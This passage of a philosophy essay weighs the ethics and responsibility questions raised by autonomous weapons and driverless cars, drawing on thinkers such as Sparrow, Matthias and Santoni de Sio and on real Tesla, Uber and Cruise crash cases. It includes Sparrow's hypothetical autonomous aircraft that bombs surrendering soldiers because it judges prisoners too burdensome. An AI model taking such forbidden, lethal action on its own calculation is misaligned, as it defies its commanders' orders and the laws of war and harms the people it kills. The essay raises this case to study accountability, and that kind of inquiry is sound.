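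A car's peaceful purpose also does not give its planner a moral reason when it steers towards the cyclist. Purves and colleagues write that they would not be too concerned if their argument ruled out driverless cars, since any machine that makes such serious decisions should have to meet a high standard, and perhaps none could.

A better distinction between cars and weapons is what the machine replaces. When a car's planner swerves, it mostly replaces a driver's reflex, while an autonomous weapon may replace a soldier's considered decision. The objection is therefore weaker for cars, but it still applies because drivers do act for moral reasons earlier in a trip.

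### Does being killed by an algorithm deny a person's dignity?

Other critics focus more on how the machine treats its victim. Christof Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, asked in 2013 whether it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they obeyed the laws of war and saved lives overall. He argued that a machine reduces its target to data and leaves them nobody to appeal to for mercy. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2012 that killing someone justly requires a human to consider the value of that person's life, and that people may not hand this task to an automated process.

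Robert Sparrow, who with Howard would ban human driving once driverless cars are safer, made a similar argument about weapons in 2016. He drew on Thomas Nagel's view that even an attack on an enemy should be directed at him as a person. Sparrow argued that a soldier who aims at another still stands in some relation to him, however hostile, but that a robot cannot, so using one to kill people fails to respect their humanity.

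One problem with this argument is that many other deaths involve no more recognition. A bomber crew may never see the people below, and a mine kills whoever steps on it, perhaps years after someone laid it. A driver reading a text message can kill a pedestrian without noticing her. The driverless car at least detects the pedestrian and takes her risk into account, although giving someone a risk score is hardly recognising her as a person. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, note that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter morally whether a human or a machine kills a combatant. They ask whether the usual objections to autonomous weapons differ from those to long-distance weapons that people guide.

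Defenders of the dignity argument could answer that somebody chose the bomber's target, even from a great height, but somebody also chose where to send the autonomous weapon and what kind of target it should attack. Heyns's point about mercy has a similar weakness. An infantryman may hold his fire if he notices that an enemy is trying to surrender, but people under a bomb have no chance to surrender. An autonomous weapon that could reliably recognise surrender would allow more mercy than many weapons that armies already use.

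Sparrow acknowledged that his argument is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a tool soldiers use to kill, he thought, then whether using it is disrespectful depends largely on convention. Today's machines are better described as tools, since their actions do not seem to be their own. Conventions can still matter a great deal. Funeral customs vary, for example, but throwing a body on a rubbish heap insults the dead wherever people regard it as an insult. Sparrow thought that even this weaker version of his argument justified banning autonomous weapons. However, an objection based on convention could fade as people got used to the machines, and it might never apply to driverless cars.

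Skerker and colleagues suggest that soldiers on each side of a war give up their right not to be attacked, but only by other human beings, who can understand the value of the life they are taking. A commander who sends a machine instead breaks this implicit agreement. The idea is ingenious, but it is hard to know what soldiers have implicitly agreed to, and many conscripts have not agreed to anything. It also gives no reason to object to driverless cars, because a pedestrian who steps off a kerb has not given anyone the right to hit her.

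Dignity does seem relevant to what a planner may take into account. The philosopher Patrick Lin imagines a car that must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old woman. Some people would spare the girl because she has more of her life ahead. Lin points out that the code of ethics of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, forbids discrimination by age. A cost function that gave the older woman's life less weight would treat her as worth less than other people. The same objection would apply to a human driver who had memorised that rule, so it isn't an objection to a machine making the choice.

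### Is a programmed choice like premeditation?

Lin also argues that choosing in advance changes the moral character of a collision. Suppose a car is waiting at a junction while children cross in front of it, and its sensors detect a truck approaching too fast from behind. The car's software is designed to avoid rear-end collisions when it safely can, so the car turns right, out of the truck's way. The truck continues through the junction and kills two of the children. If the car had stayed where it was, its passenger would probably have suffered only whiplash.

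A human driver might have made the same move in panic, and few people would call it murder, but the programmer had perhaps a year to think. Lin suggests that people could see the result as premeditated homicide if the programmer foresaw that the rule could kill children in this way, and as gross negligence if not. He also compares crash-optimising software to military targeting, because the software selects what to hit.

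The comparison with premeditated murder is strained. A murderer plans for someone to die, while the programmer wants nobody to get hurt and usually doesn't know who will be on the street. A city that sets a speed limit of 50 km/h instead of 30 also knows that some people will probably die as a result, but hardly anyone calls that murder. Having time to think is an advantage as well as a burden. Kauppinen points out in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* that programming lets people apply ethical principles to the distribution of risk in advance, instead of only judging a driver's hurried decision afterwards.

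Francis and Karhu go further and argue that people may sometimes program a machine to do what it would be wrong for a person to do in the same situation. They compare programming to acquiring a habit. Programming a car to brake for pedestrians does not make it brake on any particular occasion, and the rule may apply many times or never.

In one thought experiment, three unconscious patients, Ali, Bianca and Annabelle, have a disease that will soon develop into one of three equally likely forms. Each form is harmless to a different patient and deadly to the other two. A drug would reverse this, killing the patient who would have lived and saving the other two. Once doctors know which form has developed, giving the drug means knowingly killing one healthy person to save two, and most people would object. But suppose the doctors must program a medical robot before anyone knows, and cannot change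 the instruction later. The drug would then lower each patient's chance of dying from two in three to one in three, so it seems permissible to program the robot to give it.

One objection is that the doctors already know the robot will kill one person to save two, so not knowing the victim's name is no excuse. Francis and Karhu answer by imagining a separate drug for each patient. Giving Ali his drug halves his risk and affects nobody else, so it seems clearly permissible, like a dangerous operation that is still his best chance of surviving cancer. The same is true of giving Bianca and Annabelle theirs. If it is permissible to give each patient their drug, it is hard to see why giving all three would be wrong.

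Johann Frick proposes a test that would rule out this conclusion. He argues that when people adopt a procedure with several stages, each stage must be justifiable to every person at the time it happens, even if a machine carries it out. Suppose a doctor could start an automatic process that chose ten of 100 paralysed children by lottery, killed them in medical experiments and used the results to cure the other 90. Each child might have reason to accept the gamble beforehand. Frick thinks starting the process would still be wrong, because nobody could justify the experiments to the ten children once the lottery had picked them.

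Francis and Karhu reply that once the machine is running, the only human action left to justify is the earlier decision to start it. They argue instead that the wrong in Frick's example is killing children in order to use their bodies. They imagine a button that kills ten children at random, after which doctors study the bodies, with permission, and cure the rest. Nobody singles out a known child to be killed at any stage, yet pressing the button seems just as wrong. Their reply is persuasive about Frick's example, and it fits the car well because nobody can step in during the last half-second before a collision. It works less well for a slow machine that people can stop, because leaving it running once they know who the victim will be is a new decision.

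To apply this reasoning to cars, one has to show that the rule lowers everyone's risk. On the city street, swerving is safer for the pedestrian but more dangerous for the cyclist. Someone who is equally likely to be the pedestrian, the cyclist or the passenger has an average risk of about 0.043 if the car brakes and 0.047 if it swerves, which is a slight reason to prefer braking. But someone who walks everywhere and never cycles or takes a taxi would be much safer if the car swerved. Neither rule lowers everyone's risk, though a rule that made the car slow down earlier might.

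Programmers can also know what kind of person their rule endangers, and the charge of targeting is most plausible when they do. Lin imagines a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A planner that minimises injury would steer towards the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Even without knowing who the riders will be, the programmer knows that the rule puts them at greater risk for protecting themselves. Some riders might stop wearing helmets as a result.

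Even a rule that lowers everyone's risk may be wrong. Francis and Karhu cite Mogensen and MacAskill's variation on Kamm's ambulance case, in which a town installs software that prevents its ambulances from braking for pedestrians when stopping would cause a larger number of patients on board to die. The software might make everyone in the town safer, since anyone could need an ambulance, but most people would still find it appalling. Francis and Karhu therefore claim only that lowering everyone's risk gives a rule some justification. This answers the claim that all advance planning is like premeditated killing, but it does not show that any particular plan is acceptable.

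### Who should decide what the car does?

Long preparation gives the company time to consult others instead of making the choice alone. Jason Millar, a philosopher and engineer, argued in The Conversation that some of these choices belong to the person in the car. He imagines a car approaching a narrow mountain tunnel when a child trips and falls across the entrance. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar thinks there is no correct answer and any single rule for all such cases would be arbitrary. He compares the choice to end-of-life decisions in medicine. Doctors do not decide for a cancer patient whether to have chemotherapy, and by the same reasoning designers should not decide for passengers whether to die. He calls such decisions by designers "paternalism by design".

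In 2017 Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" that would give passengers this choice. At one end, the car would give priority to its passengers, and at the other, to people outside. In the middle, it would count everyone equally. Such a knob is easy to add to a simple cost function because it only changes the weight on the passengers' risk.

However, the knob can also change how danger is divided between two strangers, even though the passenger is asked only how much she values her own safety. With the knob in the middle, the car on the city street brakes, because braking has the slightly lower total risk. Suppose the passenger generously turns it so that her own risk counts half as much as other people's. Braking now scores 0.125 and swerving 0.12, so the car swerves. Her own risk rises from 0.01 to 0.04, as she might have expected, but the cyclist's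 rises from zero to 0.07. If she had made her own risk count double, the car would have braked and the cyclist would have been safe.

The main weakness of the medical comparison is that a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks only her own life, while a passenger who chooses to protect herself in the tunnel chooses that the child will die. Respect for her autonomy may support letting her accept more danger herself, but it does not obviously give her authority over the child. Leaving the choice to passengers is also difficult in practice, because two passengers may disagree, one may be a child, and someone who hails a driverless taxi for ten minutes may have no considered view.

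In the same year, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that the law should impose one setting on every car. They thought letting people choose their own would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated. The invented figures below show one passenger's annual chance of dying, in deaths per million.

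| | Other cars count everyone equally | Other cars favour their own passengers |
|---|---|---|
| My car counts everyone equally | 10 | 17 |
| My car favours me | 8 | 15 |

Whatever the other cars do, I am safer if mine favours me. If everyone reasons this way, we all face a risk of 15 when we could have had 10. Gogoll and Müller concluded that a mandatory setting that minimises total harm is in everyone's interest, so people have reason to accept it even if they disagree about ethics. Francis and Karhu note that Gogoll and Müller seem willing to treat an act as permissible whenever it is in everyone's interest beforehand. The ambulance example makes that principle doubtful, but a weaker version of the argument still holds, since passengers have reason to want a rule that stops them all from choosing selfishly.

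Neither proposal gives the pedestrian a setting to choose. Whoever is in the car controls the knob, and the dilemma in the table is between people who own or ride in cars. If a parliament chose the mandatory setting, pedestrians could at least vote for its members, but so could passengers and the employees of car companies. Children and many foreign visitors could not vote. A pedestrian cannot negotiate with a car that is about to hit her, so she can have a say only beforehand, through the process for making the rule. A fair procedure would give weight to people who bear the cars' risks without using them. It might also limit what anybody could choose, for example by preventing passengers from ordering the car to put strangers in grave danger to avoid a bruise.

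### Machines built to kill and machines built to avoid it

Nobody proposes giving enemy soldiers a say in how an autonomous weapon chooses its targets, because the people who launch it mean to harm them. Asaro considers this intent the fundamental difference between autonomous weapons and driverless cars. A weapon succeeds when it kills its intended target, whereas a driverless car that kills someone has failed at part of its purpose. In *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, Davey (2016) quotes Asaro as saying that "with any kind of weapon, you're intending to do harm", which brings a special legal and moral burden. Asaro would prohibit automating decisions to use violent and lethal force, and manage the safety risks of useful machines such as cars.

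Scheutz and Malle, who study how people judge robots, point out that a car can kill even though nobody designed it to use lethal force. The harm to the pedestrian is the same either way. But the trolley cases suggest that intention affects what people may do to each other. Driving that puts someone at a small risk may be acceptable when aiming the car at them would not be. Dombrovszki is right that a weapon may serve a good end, such as stopping an invasion, but it does so by killing or threatening people, whereas a car can deliver its passenger without hurting anyone.

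Dombrovszki concludes that people should either welcome both self-driving cars and autonomous weapons or reject both, unless someone finds a morally relevant difference between them. Intended harm seems to be such a difference, but some objections still apply to both. A machine's lack of moral reasons counts against both, though more heavily against a weapon that replaces a soldier's deliberate choice. The general dignity argument also applies to both and faces the same difficulty about careless humans and distant bombers. The idea that soldiers give up their rights only to other people applies only to weapons. A passenger's claim to set the car's priorities has no real counterpart in war.

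Car makers can defend some rules set in advance by showing that they lower everyone's risk, but a commander could not honestly offer this defence to the soldiers the weapon will target. The commander has to argue that they are legitimate targets, just as human soldiers attacking them would. Civilians near the target are more like the pedestrian. They chose neither the weapon nor its settings, and its makers may claim that it endangers them less than human soldiers would. If true, this would be a serious argument for the weapon, even for someone who accepted the objection about moral reasons.

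On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin in 2026.

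About 100 countries supported legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair, since governments now have a target date but have not agreed on what to produce. The talks took place under a weapons convention whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

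## Is anyone responsible when the machine chose?

The countries that proposed new rules in Geneva wanted to limit killing without human accountability as well as killing without human control. They fear that when a machine selects who gets hurt, there may be nobody who deserves the blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, which occurs when someone should be answerable for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for being answerable.

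Being answerable can mean owing compensation, deserving punishment or deserving moral blame. Compensation is money for the victim's loss, and a driver's insurer can pay it for him. People can owe it without having done wrong. In many places, for example, a dog's owner must pay for a bite that nobody could have foreseen. Punishment is a penalty for wrongdoing, such as prison or a fine. Moral blame is the judgement that somebody acted badly, along with the resentment others may feel and the guilt the person ought to feel, which an insurer cannot take on for them.

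### Machines that learn

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines do some things for which nobody can justly take responsibility. He started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires them to know the relevant facts and be able to choose among alternatives.

With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets these conditions. An instruction manual tells the operator what the machine will do, which in effect transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. In Matthias's example, someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects that.

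Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that films the terrain, records how hard each stretch was to cross and uses these records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to go there. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it gathered on Mars. In another example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower makes an executive wait half an hour on the 34th floor and miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will become as short as possible overall, but it could not have predicted or prevented that particular wait. Some errors are unavoidable, because a system that learns by trial and error has to try things that may not work.

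The argument only partly fits a driverless car. The lift goes on learning while it carries passengers, whereas a car company can train its software, freeze it and test that version before release. The company can then estimate how often the car will hit someone, even if it cannot predict whom. Matthias replies to a similar point that statistics about lifts don't guarantee how any one lift will behave, so they don't help to assign responsibility. That reply seems inadequate, because knowing about a risk can be enough for blame if taking the risk was unreasonable. A landlord who knows that one in a thousand boilers of a certain model explodes cannot escape blame by saying that he did not know which one it would be.

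### Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons

Matthias thought society would not give up learning machines and would have to find new ways to assign responsibility. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are clearly trying to surrender. The aircraft correctly identifies the surrender but attacks anyway, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a military burden. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when the aircraft made the decision.

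The programmers would deserve blame if they had been negligent, but they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted that risk. A weapon that learns from experience will also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

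Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a bombardment knows that some shells may land off target, and answers for the deaths if they do. Sparrow argues that an aircraft that really chooses its own targets is different, because the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it. At some point, he argues, it becomes unfair to punish the officer for the aircraft's choices.

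The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow thinks that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. Destroying the aircraft would punish it only if its suffering mattered morally, so that people would owe it recompense if it turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person whose death mattered as much as a human soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of sending it into battle in the soldier's place.

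Sparrow compares an autonomous weapon to a child soldier, who is too independent for his commander to fully control but too young to be held responsible for what he does. He argues that when an army kills people, even enemies, it owes them someone who can be held responsible, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. An army could always blame the commanding officer, but that risks being unjust to the officer. So using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the people who command them. Having a human approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow expects combat to become too fast for this and enemies to attack the radio links it depends on.

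Sparrow's argument applies only to machines that act on something like their own beliefs, desires and values. He did not apply it to the weapons of 2007, which he thought were still comparable to artillery. It does not cover a car's planner either, because engineers set the planner's aims and it cannot revise them.

Others doubt that responsibility requires the capacity to suffer. In the University of Bern's *Who is responsible when an AI drone crashes?* (2026), the philosopher Vera Hoffmann-Kolss says that a responsible machine would have to be aware of the good and bad consequences of its actions and decide independently, which she does not think current systems can do. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends blaming future military robots that feel no pain. They would need "machine guilt", a state that registers a wrong and its seriousness and makes the robot choose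 differently next time. This would achieve one purpose of punishment, preventing a repetition. But a software update can do that too, and nobody considers Cruise's reprogramming of its cars a punishment.

### Accepted failures

*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) rejects Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and armed them. Simpson and Müller think it obvious that Kony and his lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. Giving a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it is negligent, like handing a learner the car keys and walking away. Generals and politicians who deploy a robot that isn't good enough are negligent in the same way.

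Simpson and Müller think that a good robot could kill someone without anybody being to blame, because this is true of engineered systems in general. Each system has what they call a tolerance level, the degree of reliability it ought to have, given what it costs, what it is worth and who bears the risk. A bridge might have to carry vehicles of up to 5 tons and withstand a magnitude 5 earthquake. If it collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is responsible. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the official who inspected the bridge. If the legal standard was too low, the responsibility is public. But nobody is to blame if the bridge collapses in a flood likely only once in 300 years and strengthening it against such floods would have taken money from better uses.

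A single failure sometimes does not show whether a system is reliable enough. Simpson and Müller give the example of a malaria drug that may acceptably cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000. Only the records of many patients can show whether the drug meets this standard. The company may owe compensation to a patient who hallucinates even if it was right to sell the drug. Likewise, a car's failure to detect one pedestrian does not show whether the car is reliable enough, and its maker may owe that pedestrian compensation even if it was right to sell the car.

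On this view, whether it is wrong to use the machine depends on whether people set the tolerance fairly and the machine meets it. For autonomous weapons, Simpson and Müller require that enemy civilians face less risk than they would from an all-human army, and that the risk be as low as technology allows. They argue that reducing total deaths is not enough, using an example from the philosopher James Lenman in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, and 20 die. Another reduces the deaths to 11 but raises the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000, and those people could reasonably object. Civilians would not have that objection to a robot army that endangered them less than human soldiers would, even if the soldiers it replaced benefited more.

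For driverless cars, this means a fleet has to reduce the danger to pedestrians and to cyclists, not just the total number of deaths. The requirement that risk be as low as technology allows is harder to apply. A car can nearly always be safer by going more slowly, so the rule has to mean something like "as low as people can reasonably make it", which leaves open how much delay is reasonable.

Someone also has to set a tolerance before anyone can use it to assign blame, and car companies mostly write their own specifications. Simpson and Müller think public authorities have a duty to regulate autonomous weapons and are blameworthy for wrongful deaths if they fail to. If the same is true of cars, a government that lets a company choose its own tolerance shares the blame when that tolerance is too lax.

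### Sharing the cost among users

In 2015 Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin considered making the people who use driverless cars responsible for crashes. One option is to require them to watch the road and step in. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin object that blaming a death on someone's inattention is a kind of defamation if that person never had a real chance to prevent it. The passenger on the city street has no real chance, because the car will reach the pedestrian in less than a second.

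Another option is to hold users financially responsible because they chose to put a risky machine on the road. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin conclude that all users should share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance, and that it would be unfair to make one unlucky user pay everything. All users impose much the same risk, and luck determines whose car kills someone. If a million people used driverless cars, the cars killed ten people a year and each victim's family received $5 million, every user would pay $50 a year. A taxi company could add this to its fares.

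This is a good way to pay compensation, even when nobody did anything wrong. It does not identify anyone to blame, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin do not want to treat users as criminals. If users paid the same whichever company they chose, companies could have less reason to improve their cars. Charging more for cars with worse records would help.

### Is there a gap, and would it be bad?

Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described. He thinks responsibility is a flexible set of practices, including expressing resentment, demanding explanations and correcting behaviour, and that some may suit a machine even if others do not. After the car swerves into the cyclist, people can ask the company to explain the swerve, and engineers can correct the car or take it off the road. Tigard is right that many of these practices still apply even if nobody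 is a proper target of resentment. But the cyclist's family may want somebody to feel guilty, and correcting the software won't achieve that. His argument seems to show that the gap is narrower than Matthias thought.

John Danaher has seen both a danger and a benefit in responsibility gaps. In 2016, as The Gradient recounts, he warned that people want to punish someone when things go badly wrong. If a machine seems an unsuitable target, they may scapegoat a programmer or manufacturer. In 2022 he argued that a gap can be welcome when a choice is tragic, meaning that every option neglects some serious moral claim. Whoever makes such a choice may feel guilty for years, even if no other option would have been better. Handing the choice to a machine might remove this burden instead of passing it to another person.

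Danaher's argument is attractive when applied to the last half-second before a collision. A driver who had to pick between the pedestrian and the cyclist would probably never forget it, and sparing people that experience is a benefit. But sometimes a tragic choice arises only because of an earlier, ordinary one, such as passing a line of parked cars too fast. Companies already tend to describe their collisions as unavoidable, and the argument could give them another excuse if nobody checked what happened earlier. The engineers who write the rule for emergencies also still face the tragic choice, though they make it in an office with no victim in view.

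### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have long demanded "meaningful human control" over them, often without defining it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a definition in 2018, building on Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility. Their definition has two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do, and to recognise that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

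Neither condition requires a person to be driving, so a driverless car could be under meaningful human control with nobody on board. A car could also lack that control even with someone in the driver's seat.

Suppose the directors of the taxi company have promised the city that their cars will protect whoever is in most danger, but the engineers have programmed the planner to minimise total risk. When the pedestrian steps off the kerb, the car therefore brakes in its lane. To keep the directors' promise, it would have had to swerve, which would have left the worst-off person safer. Every part of the car worked, but its behaviour did not track the directors' reasons.

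Tracking also raises the problem of whose reasons count. The passenger may want to get to work quickly, the company may want to avoid bad publicity, and the city may want quieter streets. A car could follow the company's reasons perfectly and still treat the cyclist badly, so the definition relies heavily on the word "moral" to rule out such cases.

Tracing requires at least one person who understood enough. The passenger knows almost nothing about the planner. The engineer who set the weights understands the formula but may never have seen the street, while the manager who approved the route may know only the street. If nobody understands both, tracing fails, even though the company as a whole has the necessary knowledge. The company could ask one senior person to study how the car behaves in simulated emergencies and sign off on each version. This would help only if that person had the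 power to stop a release. Otherwise, they would mainly be taking the blame for other people's decisions. The job would also be harder with a planner trained end to end, because it has no weights on people's safety to read.

The commander who launches an autonomous weapon is the natural person to trace its attack to, but not if they have only read the manufacturer's brochure and don't understand the weapon well enough. Sparrow might still object that a commander can understand how a weapon generally behaves without controlling which vehicle it attacks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would answer that people can control a system through how they design and limit it, without controlling each of its actions.

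### What happened after the crashes

Courts and regulators have had to assign responsibility while philosophers still disagree about it. In March 2019, a prosecutor who reviewed Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020, a grand jury charged the car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms.

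By Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's standard, it was fair to hold Vasquez partly responsible, because an attentive operator would probably have had time to act. But other people's choices also contributed to the death, such as cutting the crew to one operator and delaying the brakes by a second. They had months to think about these choices, yet the courts punished only Vasquez, who had the least power over the design. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone", because the human nearest to a machine absorbs the blame, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Herzberg's death was not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because several people were to blame.

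Officials punished Cruise more for what it told them than for how its car drove. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after its car dragged a pedestrian, partly because the state considered the cars unsafe. But the fines in 2024 were for misleading or incomplete reports. Cruise paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors, in which it admitted to filing a false report. The pedestrian, who had first been hit by a Nissan whose driver fled, reportedly received between $8 million and $12 million in a settlement. No court decided whether anyone was to blame for software that could drive off with a person underneath the car.

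Supervised driving systems should be easier cases, since a human is supposed to be watching the road. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, was killed, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. In August 2025, a federal jury divided all the responsibility between McGee, at 67 per cent, and Tesla, at 33 per cent, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

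Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury had awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, so more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes is punishment, although no prosecutor charged the company with a crime.

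In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to cancel the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report. They argue that excessive punishment discourages useful inventions and that Florida law sets this limit. The limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million. No ruling on the appeal has come to light.

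Other cases have ended before a jury could divide the blame. In February 2023, a Tesla on Autopilot was traveling at about 70 mph when it hit a fire truck parked across a California freeway, killing the driver, Genesis Mendoza Martinez, and seriously injuring his brother. The family claimed that Tesla had misled the driver about what the system could do. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, reports that a judge let this claim proceed and found the name "Autopilot" to be "plausibly misleading". If the family was right, Tesla had helped cause the inattention it might otherwise have blamed on the driver. Tesla settled confidentially in September 2026.

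Tesla had also settled a lawsuit over the death of Johna Story, a 71-year-old who got out of her car on an Arizona highway in 2023 to direct traffic around a crash caused by sun glare. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving hit and killed her. Her daughter sued the company and the driver, and Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) says the terms are not public. NHTSA is still investigating whether the system fails to detect when glare, dust or fog impairs its cameras, or warns drivers too late. If it does, a driver could be relying on an alert that comes late or not at all, which would weaken the case for blaming the driver alone.

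A crash in Katy, Texas, shows how much depends on the car's data. A Tesla ran into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman, and the driver said that Autopilot was on. Her family sued him and the company (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The NTSB then found that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). This strongly suggests that the driver was responsible, but it may not clear the company. Tesla said that McGee had been pressing the accelerator too, and the jury still found Tesla one-third responsible.

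### What is missing

These crashes give little support to the claim that nobody is responsible for what machines do. In most of them, people had made identifiable mistakes, such as looking away, switching off a safety system or giving it a misleading name. Victims or their families generally received compensation, though often on secret terms. Punishment was less consistent. An operator was punished in Tempe, false reporting was punished in San Francisco and, for now, a carmaker has been punished in Florida. Someone could be morally blamed in every case, but settlements and narrow charges often meant that nobody had to say publicly who deserved how much of the blame.

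A true gap would need a crash without such mistakes. Suppose a regulator approved the taxi company's rule for emergencies after a public debate, engineers tested it thoroughly, and the fleet made the streets safer for everyone, including cyclists. Then the car swerves as the rule requires and kills the cyclist. The company or its insurer can compensate her family. But everybody did what they should have done, so punishing anyone would be unjust, and nobody deserves moral blame, just as nobody does when an extreme flood destroys a well-built bridge.

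This counts as a gap only if somebody ought to be to blame. Sparrow would say that somebody should be when a weapon kills, because soldiers and their families are owed a person who answers for the killing. With the car, the family is more plausibly owed an explanation of what the car detected, which paths it rejected, who approved the rule, and why they thought it fair to cyclists. A company can give that explanation even if it did nothing wrong, as long as it kept the records and somebody there understands them.

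## What do people want machines to decide?

After a self-driving car hits a cyclist, the company might tell the cyclist's family that the car followed a rule most people support. Psychologists have asked millions of people which rules they support, but researchers have less often asked whether people want a machine to apply any such rule when lives are at stake.

### Do people want machines to decide at all?

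*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies with online participants, mostly from the United States and Canada. In the first, some participants read that a human driver would make the life-and-death decisions in a new car, and the rest read that a computer program would. They then rated how acceptable this was from 1 to 5. The next five studies made the same comparison for parole, surgery and missile strikes.

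| Decision | People who took part | Human | Machine | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices in driving | 242 | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Whether to release prisoners on parole | 241 | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Risky surgery, after which a child dies | 240 | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Missile strike that kills four children | 242 | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.26 |
| Missile strike with a good or bad result | 485 | 3.53 | 1.90 | about 1.5 |
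| Risky surgery, after which a child recovers | 239 | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |

The effect size is the gap between the two ratings divided by the typical spread of answers, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. The fifth figure is calculated from the published averages. Participants rated the machine highest for driving, just below the middle of the scale, so they were closer to neutral than hostile about the car.

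In the driving and parole studies, people may have rated the machine lower because they expected it to decide badly. In the other studies, participants were told what happened. In the surgery story, a doctor or a computer called HealthComp decides to operate on a child who will probably be paralysed without surgery, but the operation has a 5 per cent chance of killing him. Participants found the computer less acceptable than the doctor even when the child recovered. In the larger missile study, a good result raised the ratings of both the officer and the computer, but the gap between them stayed about the same. People must therefore object to something besides bad results.

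Bigman and Gray think people object partly because machines seem to lack a mind. Participants gave the computers middling scores for thinking and planning but almost the lowest possible scores for feeling, and these scores statistically accounted for much of the gap. Véliz similarly argues that something that cannot feel cannot value anything. But a statistical link is weak evidence of a cause, and a direct test gave this explanation little support. When HealthComp spoke in an expressive voice and described its emotions, its average score for feeling rose from 1.14 to 1.95, but its acceptability rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine with feelings may also be unsettling.

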